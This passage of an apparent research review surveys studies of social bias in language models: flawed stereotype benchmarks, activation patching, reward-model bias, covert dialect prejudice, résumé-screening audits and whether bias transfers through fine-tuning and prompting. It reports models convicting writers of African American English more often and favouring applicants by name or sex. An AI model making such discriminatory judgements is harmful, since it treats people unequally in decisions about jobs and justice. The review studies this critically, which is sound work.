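Both benchmarks have well-known faults. They were written by crowdworkers, and some of the sentences don't make sense as tests of a stereotype. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, reports that, in a check, other crowdworkers accepted 80% of a sample of its examples and 62% of a sample from StereoSet. The paper presents this as a reason to prefer CrowS-Pairs, but a fifth of its sample failed. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) found considerable noise in both collections and cleaned them before use. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also criticizes CrowS-Pairs for concentrating on American biases and using short, isolated sentences, which can't reveal a bias that emerges over a longer passage. Yahia and colleagues used a corrected version of CrowS-Pairs, which deals with some of the bad sentences but not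 with this limitation.

The detailed results also show that a score's distance from 50% is not informative for religion and sexual orientation. An untrained model has random weights and knows nothing about any group, so it should score about 50%. But the untrained OLMo 2 1B scored 20.7% on the religion pairs and 28.0% on the sexual-orientation pairs. Presumably these scores reflect word length and how the software splits words into tokens, since the model had learned nothing that could produce them. By the end of pretraining, the scores had risen to 43.2% and 44.1%. Taken at face value, these final scores would mean that the model was biased against the stereotypes, but only the increase during training is informative.

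The team also tried a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The smaller OLMo models tended to choose a particular answer letter whatever the question, which can push a bias score towards zero even if the model has learned the stereotypes.

### Inside the model

A steady score could still hide a change in how the model arrives at it. To look inside, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which disrupts a model's computation and then repairs it one piece at a time. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a new list of numbers for every token, called activations. For the pair about Italy, the procedure goes as follows:

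1. In the clean run, the model processes both sentences normally. The researchers record every activation, and how much more probable the model finds the "lazy" sentence than the "diligent" one.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for "Italy", so that the model has little information about which country the sentence describes. On average this shrinks the difference between the two sentences.
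3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean activation at one token in one layer, and measure how much of the lost difference returns.

The result is a fraction:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted).

The value is 1 if this single activation restores the whole preference and 0 if it restores none. They ran the procedure on StereoSet sentences about gender, race and professions. For gender in OLMo 2 1B, before post-training, the average difference in log probability was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the first layer's activation at the word for the group recovered 70% of what the noise had removed. Across four model families and the three kinds of bias, the recovery ranged from 45% to 82% before post-training.

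In the corrupted run, 60% of the model's preference for the stereotyped sentences remained (0.145 of 0.241), even though the noise had obscured whom they were about. Other words in a sentence may reveal the group, and some information may survive the noise. But part of the preference is probably unrelated to the group. If "lazy" is a more common word than "diligent", a model may favour it for any country.

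The team then compared models before and after post-training, in the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Mostly the same words and layers mattered in both versions. The size of the preference changed modestly, with changes ranging from a 9% fall to a 14% rise. The team also recorded a clean activation in each version and put it into the other version's corrupted run. If post-training had changed how a model represents "Italy", this transplant should repair less of the damage than the model's own clean activation does. At the first layer, the amounts repaired differed by at most 2.4 percentage points, within the margin of error.

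Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the representations of bias formed in pretraining, and that effective correction must therefore happen during pretraining. The first conclusion fits the results, but the results are less surprising than they look, because post-training barely changed these models. The similarity between the weights before and after post-training was 0.987 for Llama, 0.995 for OLMo and 0.9999 for Qwen, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Researchers could probably swap activations between networks this similar on almost any subject. The second conclusion goes beyond the experiments, none of which involved trying to correct a model. The experiments also do not settle how a post-trained model answers its users.

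### Changing the corpus on purpose

A language model learns its associations from text, so they almost certainly come from its training data. Correlations between the data and these associations do not establish which feature of the data causes them, or whether changing that feature would change the model.

Mahran and Simbeck trained a model on 37 novels by women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which deal heavily with gender, marriage and class. When they searched the model's activations for recognisable themes, the most prominent were gender and kinship, as one would expect if a model reflects its training data. But most fiction has men, women and families in it, and the researchers had no model trained on other books to compare it with, so they couldn't tell whether other fiction would have produced the same themes.

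Trhlik and colleagues ran an experiment on a small relative of BERT that learns from 100 million words and takes just over 30 hours of processor time to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT. When trained on the ordinary corpus, the model also acquired its bias early, while its command of language improved more gradually. They then added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. In the nurse example, 400 windows with "she" and 100 with "he" would become 500 of each.

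The model trained on the balanced corpus had clearly lower bias, averaged across CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. It learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up. To test whether the extra sentences alone caused the improvement, the team trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. That model lost as much language ability, but its bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction must have come from balancing the genders.

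## Does later training remove the bias, hide it or reverse it?

The models behind chatbots and résumé screeners have all gone through post-training. This stage barely changed the stereotype scores of the fairly small models that Yahia and colleagues followed. Studies of what larger models say and decide about people have more mixed results. Some find that open prejudice has largely gone, while others still find prejudice when they test indirectly. A large hiring test found that newer models favour the groups that older ones disadvantaged.

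### How ratings change a model

Post-training usually begins with the written examples. If many of them show a refusal to say which nationality is laziest, the model learns to refuse as well, even when a question is worded differently. The developer then turns to the ratings. Nobody can compare millions of answers by hand, so the developer uses the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers the raters would choose. The reward model scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

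Post-training can change how a model talks about groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training clearly favoured "us" and disparaged "them", but only some of the post-trained models did.

Ratings are less suited to correcting unequal decisions. A rater who reads the logistics company's score for one applicant can see whether the reasoning is rude or careless, but can't see that the same résumé would have scored higher under another name, because that score is in a different conversation.

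Raters may also be biased, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that outsiders know little about who rated the answers in most collections. Reward models may add to the problem. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), reward models are about 4% less accurate on average with texts in African American English, and often prefer texts in mainstream English. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that they can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

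A reward model is normally built from a pretrained language model, so it can inherit bias from that model's training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in the values that reward models favour to the models they were built on, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of rating data. So even perfectly representative raters would not guarantee an unbiased reward model.

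*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gave ten reward models the same problems in standard English and in African American English, each with the same correct answer. Eight scored the two versions differently, but not in a consistent direction. Averaged over the ten, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English. The gaps were small and may not matter much in training, where a reward model compares answers to the same wording of a question. Still, the results suggest that reward models can't be relied on to correct a dialect bias from pretraining.

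### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known evidence for hidden bias comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested 12 versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear different dialects and judge the speakers. The team took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each version into prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities each model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" across the two dialects.

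The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose traits to describe ethnic groups. The traits the models assigned to people who wrote in African American English matched the 1933 answers most closely, and were even more negative. When the team asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive traits. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors showed that a general bias against non-standard English could not account for the prejudice.

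The dialect affected decisions too. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These results show that dialect can affect a model's judgement, but they don't measure how large the effect would be in a real application, because no court decides a case on a single tweet and the rates pool GPT-4 with much older models.

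To see what human feedback had done, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They rated the traits each model chose on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Traits given for African Americans by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Traits given for writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large, while the second could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that feedback conceals racism without removing it. They attribute this to developers recognising open racism and training against it, while the common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. However, the comparison involves only two models and nine prompts, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. It shows that hidden prejudice had not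 measurably decreased by GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show that feedback can't reduce it.

Later work suggests that the bias persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reused the matched tweets, asked models to rate the writers on a scale, and reports more bias when a model rates both versions together than when it rates them singly. Elle found that models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 families still reason less well about problems written in African American English. In tests on the open models, accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points when problems were written in the dialect, and by at most 1.2 when they contained typing errors or were translated into other languages. But a model can misunderstand a question without rating the person who asked it any lower, so this difference in accuracy does not replicate the findings on jobs and sentencing.

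### Passing one test and failing another

People who reject a stereotype may still show it in the timed word-pairing test that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar split in eight post-trained models. GPT-4 did well on the usual bias tests. One of these, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of these questions.

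The team then gave the models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group names beside each. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "girl" beside five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" beside five of seven sciences. The score adds the share of "girl" answers that went to the humanities to the share of "boy" answers that went to the sciences, and subtracts 1:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In another example, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested appeared. But the test forces a choice, so a model that always picks the more likely word will get a perfect score even if its preference is slight. The scores therefore show the direction of a model's bias more reliably than its strength.

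In a test closer to real decisions, the models invented two people and assigned them to roles. When GPT-4 had to divide a wedding workshop and a management workshop between Julia and Ben, it tended to put Ben in charge of management. Its word associations predicted these choices: a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise an even chance to 73%. The link may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt and its first answer could have influenced its second. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions they set the models closely mirrored the word lists.

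GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time and answered yes or no. The logistics company may therefore get less biased results by asking for a separate score for each résumé than by asking which of two applicants is better. Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have made comparisons more biased, since raters also choose between two options, but they did not test this.

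Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI ran about 45,000 prompts on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026). They conclude that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test for bias and reproduce them when it isn't. Their figures only partly support this. The models refused more often when a prompt openly asked them to choose between groups for a position of authority (16%) than when they had to complete a sentence, a less obvious test (10%). But when they did answer, their answers fitted the stereotype more often with the open prompts (98%) than with the sentence completions (82%).

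The evidence on refusals is more convincing. The models refused 13.6% of fill-in-the-blank prompts about race when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. So the models were more likely to refuse to call a low caste "polluted" than to call a high caste "pure", though they seldom refused either.

### A reversal in hiring decisions

If bias were merely hidden, it should reappear in a test that looks like ordinary work. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The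 researchers showed each model one applicant at a time and prompted it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

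The team compared men and women in the same way, with 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, positive numbers are gaps in favour of White-named or male applicants, and brackets mark gaps that chance could explain.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
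| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
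| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-named applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black-named ones. Two of those nine results, for Gemini and Grok, are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Of the 12 later models with a result for gender, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

Most of these gaps are small. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted so many applicants that White names raised the chance of an interview by a relative increase of only about 2%, compared with 50% in the field experiment whose names Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used. Only one result in the table, Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap, would fail the four-fifths rule of thumb. The model accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79.

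Names can also affect individual decisions when the average gap is near zero. In about 2,800 pairs, GPT-oss-120b accepted one applicant and rejected the other, favoring each race almost equally often. Over 40% of the White-named applicants it accepted had a Black-named counterpart whom it rejected, and about as many Black-named applicants were accepted while their White-named counterparts were rejected. Some of this may be randomness in the model's answers, which the team could have measured by submitting the same résumé twice under the same name.

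### What caused the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality, and that developers then learned to bring them back. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to no significant gap. But GPT-3.5-turbo had also been trained with human feedback, so the study compares one older post-trained model with 13 newer ones, not models before and after post-training. The newer models also differ in their corpora and size. The study includes no other models from 2023, so it cannot show whether GPT-3.5-turbo was typical of its time.

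The team also notes that models that favoured White names tended to favour men, which it sees as a possible sign of a common cause. But the pattern depends on including GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the 12 later models with results for both race and gender, the correlation is close to zero.

The study used a single prompt, and a different one might change the size of the gaps or even reverse them. It also turned off the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such reasoning lowers some implicit biases, so a company that leaves it on may get different results. Most of the models tested were small or inexpensive versions, though a company that screens thousands of résumés may well choose one of those.

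### How an association can outlast a decision

Bias in hiring decisions can reverse while a model's score on a stereotype benchmark stays steady, because the two tests measure different things. The benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, as in the pair about Italy, while Gao and colleagues recorded a decision about an applicant. An association is one influence on such a decision, and post-training can add another that outweighs it.

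Suppose a résumé has an even chance of a "yes", which means log-odds of 0 (the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no"). An association learned in pretraining lowers the log-odds by 0.1 when the name is a Black one, and the chance falls to 47.5%. Post-training then teaches the model to add 0.2 for such names whenever a prompt looks like a hiring decision:

log-odds = 0 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1.

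The chance is now 52.5%, so the model favours the Black-named applicant, although the association is as strong as before. A benchmark that tests the stereotype that Italians are lazy would not trigger the correction, so it would still detect the association. If the model had learned to respond to names and explicit mentions of race, a tweet in African American English would not trigger the correction either. On this account, the dialect study and the hiring study could both be right about the same model.

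These numbers are invented, and no one has shown that the models in the hiring study work this way. Post-training might instead have taught them to ignore names, and some other change might have produced the gaps. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model both kinds of test before and after post-training. Yahia and colleagues compared models before and after but did not test hiring decisions, while Gao and colleagues tested hiring decisions only in finished models.

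### What developers test

Developers are in the best position to run that comparison, since they have every version of their models, but the bias results they publish are much narrower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report that accompanies the model, lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists the same three. Anthropic reported that the earlier Fable 5 had similar results to previous models in this area. Only BBQ tests for stereotypes about groups such as women or Black people, and GPT-4 had already passed BBQ's unanswerable questions when Bai and colleagues found that it paired "black" with every unpleasant word.

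When developers write about "bias", they often mean political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes even-handedness as the standard the company uses to train Claude and evaluate it for bias. Fortune (2025) reported the resulting scores, ranging from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and noted that the Trump administration's procurement rules had made complaints of bias a business risk. A model could treat both parties' arguments equally and still mark down a job applicant because of their name or dialect.

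OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points the company considers most important for the model's safety. They cover subjects such as cyberattacks, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and the monitoring of its reasoning, but none concerns unequal treatment of different groups.

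## Does bias in a foundation model carry over into the applications built on it?

The logistics company prompts the foundation model, and the clinic company fine-tunes it. Either adaptation could weaken a bias from training, leave it unchanged, or add a new one.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into models fine-tuned from it, where they can do harm in a particular task. They attribute a related claim to Bommasani and colleagues, that the pretrained model mostly determines the harm. Later researchers have extended the hypothesis to prompting.

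To test whether bias carries over, researchers usually measure intrinsic bias in the base model, adapt the model to a task, measure the bias in its results, and calculate the correlation between the two measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A negative correlation means one tends to fall as the other rises.

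The meaning of a correlation between a base model's bias and an application's bias depends on what the researchers compare. Some compare many models to see whether the more biased ones produce more biased applications. Others compare occupations within a single model to see whether the jobs it links most strongly with men are also the jobs for which the application most favours men. A developer who wants to know whether a fairer model will lead to fairer applications needs the comparison between models, because the pattern across occupations can remain even if adaptation shrinks every bias.

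### Early tests

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested word embeddings rather than whole language models. They measured intrinsic bias with the test that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had used on GloVe. To get a range of values, they made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted or contradicted stereotypes, or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training.

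They then used these embeddings to train hundreds of models for two tasks. One was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a model that associates farmers with men may pick the nurse. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where a model may detect abuse of some targets better than abuse of others.

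The correlation between bias in the word embeddings and bias in the applications varied across the tests. In coreference resolution, it was moderately positive for embeddings made with word2vec and absent for those made with fastText. For English hate speech, the team looked at how many of the hateful tweets the programs caught. The correlation was moderately positive when the team had moved the word vectors after training, and moderately negative when it had changed the training text. In Spanish, the team tested bias against women and against migrants and found no overall correlation for either.

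Even before the team manipulated the embeddings, the method used to make them affected the results. With fastText, the share of flagged tweets that were actually hateful was 10 percentage points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. The programs used the embeddings without changing them, so this study doesn't test what fine-tuning does to a language model.

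Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and had 12 of them finish sentences based on Wikipedia. For each model they calculated how unequal its scores were across groups, both in an intrinsic test, which measures bias in the model itself, and in the task. Few of the correlations between the two measures were significantly positive. Scores on StereoSet, an intrinsic test, did not correlate significantly with stereotyping in the finished sentences (−0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion).

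The tests did not always measure the same thing. One intrinsic test measured how closely groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the tasks measured toxicity. When Cao and colleagues used toxic words in the intrinsic test instead, its correlation with toxicity in the completed sentences rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race. The correlations with the fine-tuned classifiers also rose, but none exceeded 0.49. Matching the tests helps, though the 0.91 comes from only 12 models.

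The same study shows how much an application's settings can matter. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-2 five prompts and generated 100 sentences from each. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, raised the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6% without any change to the model's weights.

Two other studies examined how the choice of test affects the correlation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, but took the words for the intrinsic test from the application tests. This produced moderate to high correlations for coreference resolution and little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation from an earlier experiment that had used one dataset for both measurements. When the intrinsic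 test used a different dataset, the correlation vanished, and intrinsic bias accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias. So a high correlation may arise partly because the two tests share material.

### What the fine-tuning data contribute

Steed and colleagues tried to separate a model's own bias from that of the data used to fine-tune it. In a task that resembles recruitment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to recognise 28 occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The fine-tuned model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons whose biographies had used "he" as surgeons whose biographies had used "she". The team also fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, a task in which models often flag harmless comments that mention certain groups.

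At first, the bias seemed to transfer. For the biographies, the team measured intrinsic bias by comparing the probabilities RoBERTa assigned to sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". Across the occupations, this measure had a correlation of 0.43 with the bias of the finished program. For the comments, the correlation across 50 terms for groups was 0.59.

But a correlation like this can have a common cause. If people usually write about nurses as women, both the pretraining corpus and the biographies will contain that pattern, and a program could learn it from either. The team therefore replaced RoBERTa's weights with random ones, which removed everything it had learned in pretraining, and fine-tuned it again. This version was less accurate on the biographies than the pretrained one (80.4% compared with 86.3%), but its biases were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93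 between the two. Since the random weights contained no stereotypes, the program must have learned these biases from the biographies.

For the comments, the same correlation was 0.64. Without pretraining, the typical bias was modestly smaller, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

A statistical analysis of all the experiments supported the same conclusion. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in the program's relative success at recognising women in that occupation. Reducing intrinsic bias by as much as a debiasing method had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that measure. For the comments, intrinsic bias mattered more, but still less than how often the fine-tuning data mentioned a group in toxic comments.

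Steed and colleagues also tested whether a company could remove the bias by cleaning only its own data, and this mostly failed. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation left the biases almost unchanged. For the other task, they deleted every comment that mentioned one of the groups. The pretrained program's pattern of bias afterwards had a correlation of 0.93 with its original pattern, compared with 0.09 for a program without pretraining. The pretrained program also labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The team suspects that RoBERTa had learned this from insults on the web.

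In the comments task, the bias had two sources, and either was enough to produce it. Removing pretraining made little difference to the worst biases because the model could still learn them from the comments, and cleaning the comments did little because the model had already learned them in pretraining. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can pass on a bias, although it is best known for findings that downplay transfer.

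Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), working at the bank Wells Fargo, repeated both tasks with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They too attributed most of the bias to the fine-tuning data, and found that balancing the pronouns did not help. They then found the words in BERT's vocabulary with embeddings close to "he" or "she" and removed the 75 most relevant from the biographies. This reduced the bias of the pretrained program for every occupation.

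The paper's title claims more than its results support. In the comment data, removing all mentions of a group worked only if BERT had not been pretrained, as in the earlier study. A company can delete words that reveal a person's sex from its own data, but it can't delete the associations with the word "gay" that the model learned in pretraining.

### Correcting a model before fine-tuning it

If bias transfers, a correction should transfer too. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* by fine-tuning RoBERTa twice. They first trained it to detect hate speech in posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and penalised it for relying on words such as "Muslim". Then they discarded its final classification layer and fine-tuned the rest on posts from Gab, a social network, without the penalty. They also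 repeated the test with the two datasets swapped.

The bias score is calculated from 77,000 artificial sentences that mention different groups. It adds up the gaps between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate, so a lower score means less bias.

| Training | Score after final training on Gab | Score after final training on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
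| Other dataset first, no correction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with correction | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with correction | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The corrected models did better than models trained only on the final dataset, but most of the improvement came from the extra training. For Gab, the correction itself lowered the score from 14.0 to 12.2, a drop within the variation between runs. Correcting the bias during the final training worked far better.

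In coreference resolution, the gap in performance between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences was 8.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was 10.5 points when the model had first learned to recognise occupations, and 9.3 points when that first stage included a correction for bias. Part of the correction carried over, but the model would have been less biased without the extra stage.

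Jin and colleagues used a model that is small by today's standards, and they corrected it in an added round of fine-tuning without altering pretraining. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on three newer models that had already been through post-training: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. They asked questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers. They then retrained the models to make the two answers about equally likely, while keeping the models' handling of neutral text close to the original.

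Next they fine-tuned the original and corrected models to predict, from personal records, whether people had a job, earned over $50,000 or were a good credit risk. Each cell in the table gives a gap in percentage points before and after the correction. The first row is the average gap between the probabilities of the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. The other rows are the gaps between men's and women's rates of positive predictions.

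| | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to stereotype questions | 56.0 → 5.9 | 61.4 → 9.2 | 41.8 → 2.9 |
| Employment | 5.1 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| Income | 30.8 → 30.3 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 |
| Credit | 5.0 → 11.8 | 10.7 → 7.8 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

After Arzaghi and colleagues reduced a model's intrinsic bias, fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons across three measures. They report that the overall improvement was statistically significant, with no significant loss of accuracy. Because they changed the model themselves, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation across existing models. It suggests that reducing intrinsic bias usually makes a fine-tuned model somewhat fairer.

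In Llama, however, the correction removed about nine-tenths of the intrinsic gap but less than a fiftieth of the gap in predicted income. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that uses no language model, had an even larger income gap of 32.6 points, so most of the gap must come from the records themselves. For credit, the correction more than doubled Llama's gap, perhaps because the small dataset makes the results less stable.

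Arzaghi and colleagues also trained only a logistic regression on the models' internal representations, without changing the models' weights. On the employment data, the correction then had a larger effect on the difference in accuracy between men and women than it had with fine-tuning. In Gemma, the difference fell from 19.9 to 10.4 points. With fine-tuning, it was 11.2 points without the correction and 11.1 with it. Fine-tuning seems to have removed much of the difference that the correction would otherwise have reduced.

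### What happens with prompting

Prompting adds no training data that could overwrite what the model has learned. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3, all after post-training. It used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences like the one about the nurse and the farmer. Half the sentences have a male pronoun and half a female one. In half of the full set, the grammar allows the pronoun to refer to either person.

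Earlier studies had typically used one measure for the base model and another for the application. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure for both. For each of 40 occupations,

selection bias = % chosen with a male pronoun − % chosen with a female pronoun.

The team measured intrinsic bias by having each model continue a text, and bias after adaptation by giving it the same sentences as multiple-choice questions, with or without worked examples. If a model chooses "carpenter" in 80% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", its score for carpenters is +50. Across the occupations, the correlation between the intrinsic and adapted scores was at least 0.94 in every model.

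So the pattern of bias persisted, but its size could change a lot. The overall score is the average of the occupations' absolute scores. In Llama 3 70B, this score fell from 21.96 when the model continued a text to 9.88 when it answered multiple-choice questions without examples.

A correlation doesn't show a change like this because, like the R² values for Stable Diffusion, it doesn't depend on how steep the line is. If prompting halved every occupation's score, the correlation would still be 1.

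With three worked examples in the prompt, all four models had lower scores than when they continued a text, although Falcon's hardly changed:

| Model | Continuing a text | Multiple choice with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 |

The choice of examples also mattered. Llama 3 8B had a bias score of 30.6 after 100 examples that fitted gender stereotypes, and 15.1 after 100 that contradicted them and featured the most stereotyped occupations most often. The correlation with its intrinsic bias was above 0.9 in both cases. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change the amount of bias by a factor of about two, while the pattern stays nearly the same.

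Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, also told the models either to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. The correlations stayed at 0.92 or higher with either instruction. Such a correlation is evidently a poor measure of how much harm an application will do.

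Sivakumar and colleagues also compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses written examples. The pattern across occupations barely changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The overall intrinsic score fell from 40.9 to 34.1 in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. They conclude that instruction tuning does not substantially change a model's intrinsic biases or its tendency to pass them on.

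However, the figures for prompted models went in the opposite direction. On multiple-choice questions with three examples, Mistral's bias score rose from 23.5 before instruction tuning to 29.2 after it, and Falcon's rose from 26.2 to 27.1. In both families, the instruction-tuned version had less intrinsic bias but was more biased in use. Falcon's difference is small, and Mistral's may be due to a change in accuracy. Before instruction tuning, Mistral answered only 74% of the unambiguous questions correctly, compared with 93% afterwards, and more random answers would show less bias. Still, these two models show that a lower intrinsic score doesn't guarantee a less biased application.

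### Is the result the same for other groups?

For groups other than men and women, Sivakumar and colleagues used BBQ-lite, a version of the question-answering benchmark that GPT-4 had done well on. In this part of the study they measured how often a model chose a group in answer to negative questions, such as who had been a rude guest, as a share of all the times it chose that group. The lowest correlations they report between intrinsic and prompted bias are:

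| Category | Correlation of at least |
|---|---|
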